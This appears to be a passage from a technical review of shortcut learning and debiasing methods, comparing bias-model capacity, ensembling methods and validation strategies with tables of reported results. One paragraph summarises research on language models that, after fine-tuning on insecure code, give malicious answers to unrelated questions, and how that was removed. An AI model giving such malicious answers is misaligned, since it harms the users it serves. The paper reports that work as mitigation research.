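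In the worked example with two features, the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the genuine signal 80%. If both models detect the shortcut, then in ordinary PoE each could contribute half of the shortcut's log-odds, 1.10, and the ensemble would still predict the correct probability of 90%. The only penalty is that the bias model's own prediction is too close to 50%, which adds just 0.014 to the loss and so gives little incentive to remove the shortcut from the main model.

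Refitting prevents this compromise. Each classifier now makes the best prediction it can from its own model's outputs, so both assign a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 81 to 1, which is a probability of 98.8% when the correct one is 90%. The ensemble is then badly wrong whenever the shortcut fails, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to remove the shortcut from one of the two models.

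The table gives the average loss for four ways of dividing the features.

| Bias model has | Main model has | Ensemble loss | Bias model's own loss | Total, with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Genuine signal | 0.252 | 0.325 | 0.317 |
| Shortcut | Both | 0.371 | 0.325 | 0.436 |
| Genuine signal | Shortcut | 0.252 | 0.500 | 0.353 |
| Both | Nothing | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

Duplicating the shortcut now raises the loss by 0.119, about eight times as much as the compromise did. The intended division, in the first row, also has a lower loss than the reverse division in the third, but only because the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the genuine signal does in this example. The second term of the loss favours the more predictive feature, whether or not it is the shortcut.

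The last row has the lowest loss. If the bias model can learn both features, the method rewards it for doing so, and the main model learns nothing. The independence step doesn't prevent this, since a model that has learned nothing is independent of everything. The main model learns the genuine signal only if the bias model is too weak to learn it.

### How strong the smaller model can be

The clearest evidence of this is a check in which Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both models. The results were consistently poor, often worse than with no debiasing. The bias model often matched or beat the main model on in-distribution data, as predicted in the last row of the table.

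Their image experiments give a rough idea of how much weaker the bias model has to be. The main model was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and the bias model was a small classifier that read the features from one of its early stages. Using features from the first residual block (a group of layers with a connection that skips over them) improved results. Features from the second block helped slightly less, and those from the third made results worse. Clark and colleagues mention this in a footnote without giving scores, so the size of these differences is unknown.

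With BERT, a bias model that read the third or sixth layer brought no improvement, possibly because even BERT's lower layers can represent a great deal. Ghaddar and colleagues later got an improvement using the third layer, but they relied heavily on restraining the bias model.

Clark and colleagues sometimes got near-chance results with frozen smaller models, but in the same year Sanh and colleagues improved BERT's accuracy on HANS with a frozen TinyBERT. The most likely reason for the difference is that TinyBERT was much weaker relative to its main model. It has 4% as many parameters as BERT-base, while Clark and colleagues allowed up to half as many and deliberately chose models that do well by themselves.

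The difference also shows in accuracy. The smaller models are accurate enough that subtracting them leaves the main model very little to learn. TinyBERT alone achieves about two thirds of BERT's improvement over chance on MNLI. The full image network got 90.7% right, and the classifier that read only its first residual block got about 81%, nearly nine tenths of the improvement over chance. In visual question answering, the smaller model scored 67% on the ordinary dataset and the main model 73.4%.

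The explanation is less certain for MNLI. The smaller model there was a simplified version of Decomposable Attention, which reached 72.2% in He and colleagues' experiments, only five points above TinyBERT. This gap may matter less than what the two models learned. TinyBERT followed the overlap rule almost perfectly on HANS, but there are no HANS results for the simplified Decomposable Attention model. Clark and colleagues also give no scores for the frozen runs, so the near-chance results may not have been on MNLI.

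### Results compared with ordinary training

The next table compares mixed capacity ensembling with ordinary training, with the same method without the independence step, and with a bias model designed for the known shortcut. All scores are averages over at least ten runs, except the known-shortcut score on HANS, which comes from the 2019 paper. "Animals" contains ImageNet photographs from six classes, all with misleading backgrounds. "Digits" contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where the colour indicates the right digit in 90% of training images and is random in testing.

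| Test set | Ordinary | No independence step | Full method | Known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP, main model alone | 57.7% | 37.3% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| VQA-CP, with answer pruning | – | 59.1% | 68.4% | – |
| MNLI hard | 75.6% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Animals | 78.4% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Digits | 67.8% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |

The method beat ordinary training on every out-of-distribution test set without any information about the shortcut. In-distribution accuracy fell by about one point on MNLI, less than that on the animals, and about four points on visual question answering. The gain of 3.4 points on HANS is about half of what Sanh and colleagues got with a frozen TinyBERT, which lowered MNLI accuracy by three points. Clark and colleagues suggest that their method may remove only part of a shortcut, which would explain both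 the smaller gain on HANS and the smaller drop on MNLI.

The independence step mattered most on VQA-CP, where the main model scored 20 points below ordinary training without it. The bias model for this dataset is very capable because it reads the main model's intermediate representations of the question and the image. With the joint loss alone, it evidently learned much of the task itself. Halving the weight on the bias model's loss to 0.1 raised the main model's score from 37.3% to 55.8%, which fits this explanation.

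Answer pruning recovers some of the useful information that the bias model captured. For example, a question that starts with "How many" needs a numerical answer, but a main model trained to avoid the question-type shortcut may have lost that knowledge. At test time, the method discards any answer to which the bias model gives a very low probability, and the main model chooses among the rest. The threshold is low enough that pruning discards the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution data. Pruning added 2 points to the full method and 22 points to the version without the independence step.

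The independence step lowered accuracy on the animals by a point. Clark and colleagues trace this to the network's nearly perfect accuracy on its training data. If one model's outputs separate the training examples perfectly, a classifier fitted to them can become almost arbitrarily confident, limited only by a penalty on its weights. The fit is then a poor guide to what those outputs would predict on new images, so the penalty for duplication is no longer meaningful. Memorization is therefore a problem for this method, as it is for frozen bias models.

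The weight of 0.2 came from development sets drawn from the same distribution as the challenge sets. A single value worked on all of these tasks, which reduces the concern about tuning on that distribution but doesn't remove it.

### A method in which the deeper network takes the shortcut

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, also train two networks of different capacity together, and get the opposite division. One branch is deep and the other shallow. The method adds their features and passes the sum to a shared linear classifier $f$:

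$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(f(\phi_{\text{deep}}(x) + \phi_{\text{shallow}}(x))\big)$$

Because $f$ is linear, adding features amounts to adding logits, so this is a form of PoE. Neither branch has its own loss. After training, one branch can be tested without the other.

The table gives results on two datasets in which 1% of the training images are counterexamples. In Coloured MNIST, each digit nearly always has its own colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class of photograph nearly always has its own kind of damage, such as blur or snow. The standard deviations are over five runs.

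| Dataset | Branch | Accuracy on counterexamples | Accuracy where the shortcut works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 5 layers | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| | 3 layers | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 88.3 ± 2.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 3.0 ± 1.3 | 99.3 ± 0.5 |
| | 3-layer network | 38.5 ± 1.0 | 76.7 ± 2.2 |

The deep branch followed the shortcut almost perfectly, and the shallow branch learned mostly the genuine signal. When both branches had five layers, it became unpredictable which branch would learn which. On the counterexamples of Coloured MNIST, one branch scored 45% and the other 17%, with standard deviations of 22 and 8 points.

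Parameter count made much less difference. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues gave the deep branch more parameters than the shallow one, about the same number, or fewer. The deep branch learned the shortcut every time, with 2% to 3.5% accuracy on counterexamples. The shallow branch scored 29.8%, 28.6% and 39.1% respectively, so it did best when it had more parameters than the deep branch.

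They explain this in terms of rank, the number of independent directions a network needs to represent a feature. The shape of a digit needs many more directions than its colour. Deeper networks tend to squeeze their representations into fewer directions, so a feature that needs many is less likely to survive to the last layer. Their theorem assumes that all features are equally informative about the label and that each layer discards part of the representation at random, so it is better read as a simplified model than as a proof about trained networks.

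Two measurements support the explanation. In untrained networks of three, four and five layers, a linear classifier read both colour and digit less accurately as depth increased, but its accuracy fell faster for the digit. Early in ordinary training, colour became easy to read from both the three-layer and five-layer networks, while the digit was easier to read from the three-layer network.

The evidence from larger networks is less consistent. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a linear classifier could identify an object's class 18.7% of the time from ResNet-8, 24.3% from ResNet-32 and 12.9% from ResNet-50. If depth alone mattered, ResNet-8 should have scored highest. Results were also inconsistent in a test that varied the depths of the two branches. A three-layer branch's accuracy on counterexamples rose from 72.2% to 87.4% as its partner grew from four layers to seven, but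 a six-layer branch did better with a seven-layer partner (80.4%) than with an eight-layer one (69.6%).

In a second stage, the method freezes both branches and trains a full-size model by PoE, with the deep branch as the bias model. The full-size model also learns to match the shallow branch's predictions. The table compares it with ordinary training and with Learning from Failure, the earlier reweighting method. Counterexamples make up 1% of the training data and all of the last two test sets.

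| Test set | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | DeNetDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 50.3% | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Faces (age and gender) | 56.7% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| Activities | 57.7% | 57.7% | 73.8% |

These are large gains, although Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned the two branches extensively on a small unbiased validation set with shortcut labels. The second stage also shows that a deep network can be a useful frozen bias model, provided that another network learned the genuine signal instead while the bias model was being trained.

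### Why the two methods divide the features differently

One likely cause is the extra loss on the bias model. If we drop that term from the four-way table above, three of the four divisions have the same loss of 0.252, including the intended one and its reverse. DeNetDM's loss has no term that determines which branch should learn the shortcut, so small differences between the architectures can determine which one does. Mixed capacity ensembling has the extra term, which trains the smaller model to predict well alone, and early in training the easiest way to do that is to use the shortcut.

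The digit experiments come closest to a direct comparison, because both groups used colour as a shortcut for handwritten digits. Clark and colleagues' smaller model had one fully connected hidden layer, and their main model added a convolutional layer. The main model's out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 11 points even without the independence step, so the extra loss alone seems to have moved much of the colour shortcut into the smaller network. However, the two groups' datasets differ in size and in how often colour indicates the correct digit (90% and 99%). Adding the extra loss to DeNetDM's shallow branch, with everything else unchanged, would be a cleaner test, but neither group reports one.

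The difficulty of the task also matters. A three-layer network can recognize handwritten digits, so both branches in DeNetDM are able to learn both features. Comparative advantage then decides which branch learns which feature. The deep branch may be good at both, but it is relatively better at colour. On MNLI, by contrast, a small network has great difficulty learning when one sentence follows from another, so anything it does learn has to be simple.

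*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* supports DeNetDM's finding under the same condition. In its artificial datasets, the genuine signal is correct 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut has 64 times the amplitude in the input. The deeper the network, the more it over-relied on the shortcut, while linear models were relatively unbiased. But in these experiments even the weakest network, a linear model, could use both features. If it could have used only the shortcut, it would have had to rely on it.

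A shallow network also differs from the shallow part of a deep one. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image networks side by side with some layers shared, one network on clean data and the other on data with a shortcut. They varied which layers were shared to measure how much each part of a network contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean images. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later layers mostly by losing features that would have been useful without it.

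That pattern is compatible with both methods. In mixed capacity ensembling, a bias model attached to the first residual block uses the layers where the shortcut is encoded, and in DeNetDM, the separate shallow network lacks many of the later layers where the genuine signal gets lost. However, Tsoy and Konstantinov found no single layer responsible for the shortcut, and the pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures. They doubt that there is a general rule for which layers to treat.

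### Where fine-tuned language models store the shortcut

If shortcuts are the simplest thing a model learns, a compressed version of what it has learned should keep the shortcut and lose the task. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, report nearly the opposite for language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned three models on four classification datasets and calculated how much each weight matrix had changed. They then split each change into components using singular value decomposition:

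$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component responds to one direction in the input, $v_i$, and writes to one direction in the output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Sun and Troitskii kept only the strongest components, without further training.

Reliance on the shortcut was measured as the difference in accuracy between examples that follow it and examples that don't. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, this gap could be reduced by 23% to 68% with a loss of less than two points of accuracy. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the components gave the best results. The largest reduction was on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain groups often occur together with toxic language. That 68% reduction is about threefold, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim of a reduction of up to five times.

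Keeping the weakest components or a random selection worked much worse, so a component's strength matters. But the weaker components still contribute to the change, since it takes 73% to 78% of all components to account for 90% of its squared size. This spectrum looks much the same for every dataset. Sun and Troitskii therefore infer the shortcut's location only from the effects of removing components.

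Two things weaken that inference. Sun and Troitskii chose the number of components that gave the best result on the evaluation data, which makes the reductions look somewhat larger than they would be on new data. Removing most of a fine-tuning update also moves the model back towards its state before it learned the shortcut. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from this, but don't separate the two effects.

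Their comparison with LoRA tests low capacity more directly. LoRA fine-tunes a model while limiting the change in each weight matrix to a fixed number of components, called the rank. If limited capacity made a model learn the shortcut first, low-rank models should rely on it more. But on CivilComments, models with ranks from 16 to 256 had gaps close to that of full fine-tuning. With the smallest rank, the gap was sometimes smaller, but accuracy was lower too.

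Pre-training is a plausible reason. A small update to a large language model can use everything the model already represents, including much of what it needs to recognize a toxic comment. The genuine signal may then be about as easy to learn as the shortcut. A TinyBERT trained on MNLI has far less to draw on. Rank also limits how many directions an update can use, which is different from limiting how complex a pattern the whole model can compute.

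Shortcuts are sometimes in the strong components. Sun and Troitskii put a marker at the start of every negative film review in a training set and none of the positive ones. The model came to rely on the marker so heavily that its score on a balanced test set fell from 88% before fine-tuning to 51% after. Keeping the strongest 20% of the components reduced the gap by only about 24% in the smallest model. They describe the marker as the only signal that fine-tuning could learn. The text of the reviews also reveals the label, but the model could already classify it well, so fine-tuning had little else to add.

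Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) find the unwanted feature in the single strongest component of a LoRA update, as they report in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They studied models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and can then start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In their account, the model has learned a malicious persona along with the task. They fine-tuned a model once, recorded the strongest component at each weight matrix, and then trained again from the start while blocking changes along those components. For a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the gain on the coding task.

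The two results can be reconciled. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest component identifies the unwanted feature if that feature pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, and if the push is large compared with that of a varied task. A persona that runs through the whole dataset and a marker on every negative review both fit this description. Group mentions in CivilComments are linked much more loosely to toxicity, so they would produce a weaker and less consistent push.

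Theory about simpler networks leads to a similar conclusion. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks on clustered data and shows that they learn features of the larger clusters faster, and that these features also have more influence on the output after training. If most examples share a shortcut, the network therefore learns it first, and the shortcut still has more influence once training ends. The features in this theory are functions of the input, not components of a weight update, so it doesn't directly contradict the result on CivilComments. But under this theory, a shortcut's advantage depends on how common it is, not only on how simple it is.

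*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* calls the assumption that shortcuts are learned faster or have simpler representations "tenuous". The experiments with two networks suggest a narrower, more defensible version, which is that low capacity makes a model rely on the shortcut if it can represent the shortcut but not the genuine signal. If the model can represent both, its size doesn't determine which one it learns, and depth, pre-training, the loss and the frequency of the shortcut can all affect the result.

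This makes small size a less dependable safeguard than it was for TinyBERT. The smallest language model that Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned has over 100 times as many parameters as TinyBERT and more than four times as many as BERT-base, the main model in Sanh and colleagues' experiments. On a task like MNLI, a bias model of that size would probably learn much of the genuine signal, even if it were much smaller than the model it was meant to debias.

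## Choosing a bias model without seeing the test distribution

The best bias model is the one that gives the main model the highest out-of-distribution accuracy. Developers usually can't measure this because their validation set comes from the same distribution as the training data, so the shortcut still works on it.

Choosing by accuracy on that set favours the bias model that debiases the least. In the worked example with two features, a main model that follows the shortcut gets 90% accuracy in distribution, while one that follows the genuine signal gets 80%. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on Waterbirds. They ran three debiasing methods, including Learning from Failure, with many different settings. For each method, the setting with the highest validation accuracy did no better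 on the worst-performing group than ordinary training.

Choosing the setting with the highest validation accuracy can lower worst-group accuracy. The "price of unawareness" measures this loss as the best worst-group accuracy that any setting reaches, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the chosen setting. Early stopping can make the loss larger. A network's accuracy on the majority of examples drops temporarily while it unlearns the shortcut, so if a developer stops training at the first dip, the network still relies on the shortcut.

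### Tuning on the challenge set

Many researchers avoid this problem by tuning on data that resembles the test set. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) notes that earlier studies either do this or don't say how they tuned.

On an ordinary benchmark, tuning on the test set does fairly little harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy only mildly and barely changed which models performed best. But their validation and test sets came from the same distribution. A challenge set comes from a different one, so tuning on it reveals how the shortcut behaves there.

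Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* how much knowing the test distribution can matter on VQA-CP, where common training answers are rare in the test set. They wrote a program that ignores the image and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, while the best published methods they list got 72.8% and 31.1%.

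They also trained a standard model with a penalty for giving the correct answer when the question came with a random image. A stronger penalty discourages answering from the question alone, much as a stronger bias model should. The "other" questions in the table are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Penalty | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP test, all | VQA-CP test, "other" | Retrained and tested on the original dataset |
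|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 59.2% |
| 12 | 54.2% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 57.2% |

Tuning on overall test accuracy would select a penalty of 12, but the model trained with it does no better than the unpenalized one on "other" questions and scores over ten points lower on held-out training questions. Most of its gain comes from yes/no questions, where its 83.9% accuracy is about what the random guesser gets.

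Some methods are more sensitive to the tuning data than others. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) tuned several methods on validation sets in which the shortcut ranged from reversed to exaggerated. In a dataset of celebrity faces where few blond people are men, accuracy on blond men varied most for three methods, one of which, RUBi, uses a bias model.

Under a fair protocol, researchers would finalize the bias model and all other settings without access to the challenge set, any data drawn like it, or any labels showing which examples contain the shortcut. They also wouldn't know how the test set was built, because knowing that VQA-CP reverses the common answers is enough to do well on it. Zhao and colleagues' procedure for choosing a bias model size for each shortcut doesn't meet this standard, because it needs labelled counterexamples.

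One alternative is to tune on one shortcut and test on another. Clark and colleagues considered something like this in 2019, but none of their datasets had a development set with a related but different shift. Developers could also plant an artificial shortcut in their own training data, like the digit that Sanh and colleagues used, and choose the bias model that learns it while learning as little else as possible. Neither approach reveals the real shortcut, but a bias model strong enough to learn a planted digit may be too weak to learn word overlap.

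The strictest option is to use only data from the training distribution, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) does for a different kind of task. It cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's argument that an algorithm is incomplete without a model-selection method. By that standard, a paper that proposes a small bias model should also explain how to choose its size.

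### Four checks and how they mislead

Developers can still look for signs that a bias model is too weak or too strong. The third check in this table needs a challenge set, so it suits a shortcut the developer already knows about.

| Check | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Bias model's accuracy on unseen examples | Close to chance | Close to the main model's |
| Bias model's confident errors | Few, because it is rarely confident | Few, and many are ambiguous or mislabelled examples |
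| Main model on both halves of a challenge set | High where the shortcut works, low where it fails | Low on both, or high only where the shortcut fails |
| Main model's in-distribution accuracy | Same as ordinary training | Far below ordinary training |

Accuracy is the easiest property of a bias model to measure, but developers can infer little from it about what the model has learned. They should at least compare it with chance and with the main model's accuracy. By that comparison, TinyBERT was much weaker than Clark and colleagues' small image classifier, but no cutoff between the two is known. A model that sees only part of the input can also score higher without learning the task.

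Confident errors are more informative because they can reveal the shortcut itself, as TinyBERT's did for negation and overlap. But people mostly notice patterns they are already looking for. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that the share of counterexamples that a model misclassifies falls quickly during training, at a rate that varies by dataset. They avoid having to choose when to collect errors by grouping examples according to their loss over the whole of training, then balancing the groups.

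Looking at the examples the bias model gets confidently right also helps, since these get little weight in the main model's training. When Dagaev and colleagues did this for pictures of planes and ships, most of the images with almost no weight contained the planted shortcut. If a real dataset's low-weight images looked like ordinary planes and ships, the bias model would probably be too strong.

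With a challenge set, good scores on both halves are strong evidence about that one shortcut, but not about any other.

In-distribution accuracy should usually fall a little, but it is hard to know by how much. Trying bias models of several strengths may help. In the worked example, as the bias model gets stronger, accuracy drops from 90% to 80% when the main model stops following the shortcut, stays there over a range of strengths, and then drops to 50% when the bias model leaves the main model nothing to learn. A plateau like this would be a better guide than any single score, although noise could easily hide it on real data.

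Developers also need to test the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Teney and colleagues found that researchers usually retrained their models on the original visual question answering dataset before measuring in-distribution accuracy. That dataset has more balanced answers, so the debiasing had less effect. In the table above, retraining makes the strongest penalty appear to reduce in-distribution accuracy by 2.7 points, when it really reduces it by 10.5.

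### Using the bias model to build a validation score

If the bias model has learned mainly the shortcut, the validation examples it gets wrong can serve as a challenge set. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) group validation examples by their true label and the bias model's prediction. They score the main model by either its average accuracy across the groups or its lowest, so a main model that repeats the bias model's mistakes gets a low score.

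Their bias model is a linear classifier on top of a network that learned to represent images without labels. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.2% with ordinary training to 86.5% on the celebrity faces, and from 72.6% to 86.1% on Waterbirds. They used no shortcut labels for training or tuning.

The score depends on the bias model being weak enough. If the bias model gets every validation example right, there is no group of mistakes, and the score becomes ordinary accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues compared their bias model, a linear classifier, with one trained end to end on the labels, which can fit the training set completely. On damaged photographs, the correlation between the validation score and test accuracy was 0.82 with the linear classifier and 0.69 with the end-to-end model, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

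In the worked example, the score ranks the main models correctly when the bias model follows only the shortcut. A main model that follows the shortcut scores 50%, because it gets every example right in two groups and wrong in the other two, while one that follows the genuine signal scores 80%. But if the bias model has learned only the genuine signal, the main model that follows the shortcut scores 90% and the other scores 50%, so the developer would choose the wrong one. The score is therefore useful for choosing a main model once there is good reason to trust the bias model, but using it to choose the bias model itself is much riskier.

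### Comparing a small network with a large one

Dagaev and colleagues suggest testing whether a dataset has a shortcut by training a small network and a large one on it. If the small network does nearly as well as the large one, the dataset may have a shortcut.

The experiments used handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut, and photographs of 200 kinds of object, with a distinct visual style for each kind. For the digits, the small network was a linear classifier and the large one was ResNet-56. The last two columns show accuracy on test images with the shortcut removed.

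| Training data | Small | Large | Small, no shortcut in test | Large, no shortcut in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 97.0% | 99.9% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| Plain digits | 90.8% | 99.6% | – | – |
| Stylized photographs | 70.1% | 88.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary photographs | 8.5% | 41.4% | – | – |

On coloured digits, the gap between the networks was only 2.9 points, and the large network did rely heavily on colour. But the gap on plain digits was also small, at 8.8 points, because recognizing digits is easy. Someone who had only the coloured version couldn't tell from the gap whether the data had a shortcut or the task was easy.

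The test works much better on the photographs. The small network achieved about 80% of the large network's improvement over chance when the shortcut was present, and about 20% when it was absent. A small gap between the two networks is therefore a serious warning only if we have an independent reason to think the task is hard. Dagaev and colleagues give the example of a perceptron, a one-layer network, that successfully classifies medical images.

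The data may still contain a shortcut when the gap is large. The small network may be unable to represent the shortcut, as a linear classifier on word counts can't represent overlap between two sentences, or the shortcut may be too rare to raise the network's accuracy much.

A network that is useful for detecting a shortcut can still be a poor bias model. The linear classifier trained on coloured digits correctly classified 61.7% of plain ones, so it had learned a good deal about digit shapes, and PoE would remove some of that knowledge from the main model. Dagaev and colleagues say that no simple procedure guarantees the right choice of small network.

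### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A bias model can pass every check for one shortcut and still leave the main model relying on another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets with two shortcuts each, three using pairs of number sequences and three using pairs of sentences. The targeted shortcut is a particular number or word that tends to go with one label. The hidden shortcut is a match between the two inputs, similar to word overlap.

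They debiased BERT against only the targeted shortcut. The table shows how often BERT's predictions agreed with the hidden shortcut (50% means no influence) and its accuracy on test data with neither shortcut.

| Task | Hidden shortcut: ordinary | Reweighting | PoE | Accuracy: ordinary | Reweighting | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
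| Larger sum | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 83.0% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| Divisibility of sums | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 67.6% | 67.1% | 70.1% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Commonsense | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% |

Debiasing reduced agreement with the targeted shortcut, the usual measure of success, from between 85% and 99% to about 50%. But reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in all six tasks, and accuracy without shortcuts hardly improved. Self-distillation raised reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and slightly lowered it in the other three.

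Ravichander and colleagues used an idealized bias model that captures only the targeted shortcut, and they didn't vary its capacity. It still behaves like a model just strong enough to detect a single word but too weak to compare two sentences. A stronger one might capture both shortcuts, but it might also learn the task.

On the hardest tasks, no size of bias model would have helped. When Ravichander and colleagues removed the hidden shortcut from the divisibility and commonsense data, BERT's accuracy stayed close to 50% with or without debiasing, apparently because it couldn't learn the genuine signal from the data it had. On the easiest number task, PoE raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2% when there was only one shortcut.

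### When the shortcut is rare or absent

Kuang and colleagues report that shortcuts tend to be weaker and rarer in real data than in the standard benchmarks. In COMPAS, a dataset of predictions about reoffending, only 15% of examples had a feature clearly tied to one label.

To see why this is likely, suppose that nearly all pictures with a skateboard show men. The absence of a skateboard is weak evidence about gender, because most pictures of men don't have one either. For both presence and absence to be strong evidence, skateboards would have to be about as common as men. Real data can occasionally look like the benchmarks, however, as Kuang and colleagues found for heavy makeup and gender in the celebrity faces.

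They then tested Learning from Failure on coloured digits with different shortcut patterns. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set. For the last column, they scrambled patches of the images before giving them to the bias model, which destroys the digit's shape but mostly keeps its colour.

| Shortcut in the training data | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | With scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|
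| Every colour indicates a digit, 98% reliable | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Every colour indicates a digit, 50% reliable | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| One colour in ten indicates a digit, 98% reliable | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Debiasing helped only in the first row, which is the standard benchmark. In the other rows, it lowered performance by more than 20 points because the bias model had little to learn except the digits themselves. A developer who chose a bias model on the standard benchmark would therefore probably choose one that is far too strong for data with a rare or weak shortcut.

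Scrambling prevents most of the damage without making the bias model smaller, but it doesn't always make debiasing better than ordinary training. On MNLI, a related method that gives extra weight to a first model's errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%. Shuffling the words that the first model saw raised it only to 75.7%. Checking whether ordinary training does better is therefore useful before choosing how strong a bias model should be.

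### Several shortcuts in large language models

Simple features can still mislead much larger models, especially when several occur together. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, wrote 6,000 sentence pairs with five features that all push towards "entailment". The hypothesis is much shorter than the premise, shares most of its words, has a similar meaning, contains a word like "might", and refers to someone in a mostly male job as "he". Each pair in a second set has three of the five features. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasons at length before answering.

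| Model | Three features | Five features | Three, with thinking | Five, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 53.2% | 71.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 55.8% | 87.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 82.3% | 63.4% |

Newer models may do better, and some of the drop may come from debatable labels. In one pair, the premise is about a constable called Alex and the hypothesis says "he". Sun and colleagues label it neutral because Alex could be a woman, but many readers would assume that "he" means Alex. All the neutral pairs in the five-feature set are of this kind, and they make up a third of the data, so a model that made the same assumption could score at most 67%. The labels don't explain the whole drop, since the models also made more mistakes on contradictions than on entailments.

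Sun and colleagues tested four debiasing methods on three open models. The best one raised accuracy on the five-feature set by 1.6 points for Qwen3-235B and 7.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contained no examples. None of these methods trains a bias model, so the study does not test the effect of bias model capacity. Shen and colleagues' work on reward models comes closer to testing this at a similar scale, but it isn't clear whether they changed the bias model's size separately from the main model's.

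The five features would probably need bias models of different strengths, since detecting the word "might" is much easier than judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. A bias model that can judge similarity of meaning may also be able to learn much of the task.

Shortcuts can also hide each other when they push a model towards different labels. Sun and colleagues collected pairs with similar meanings, which push models towards "entailment", and pairs with few shared words, which push them towards "neutral". Gemma 3 27B's accuracy was 73.6% on the first set and 71.5% on the second, but 74.3% on pairs with both features, where the two effects partly cancel out. A developer who looked only at accuracy on pairs with both features could miss both shortcuts.
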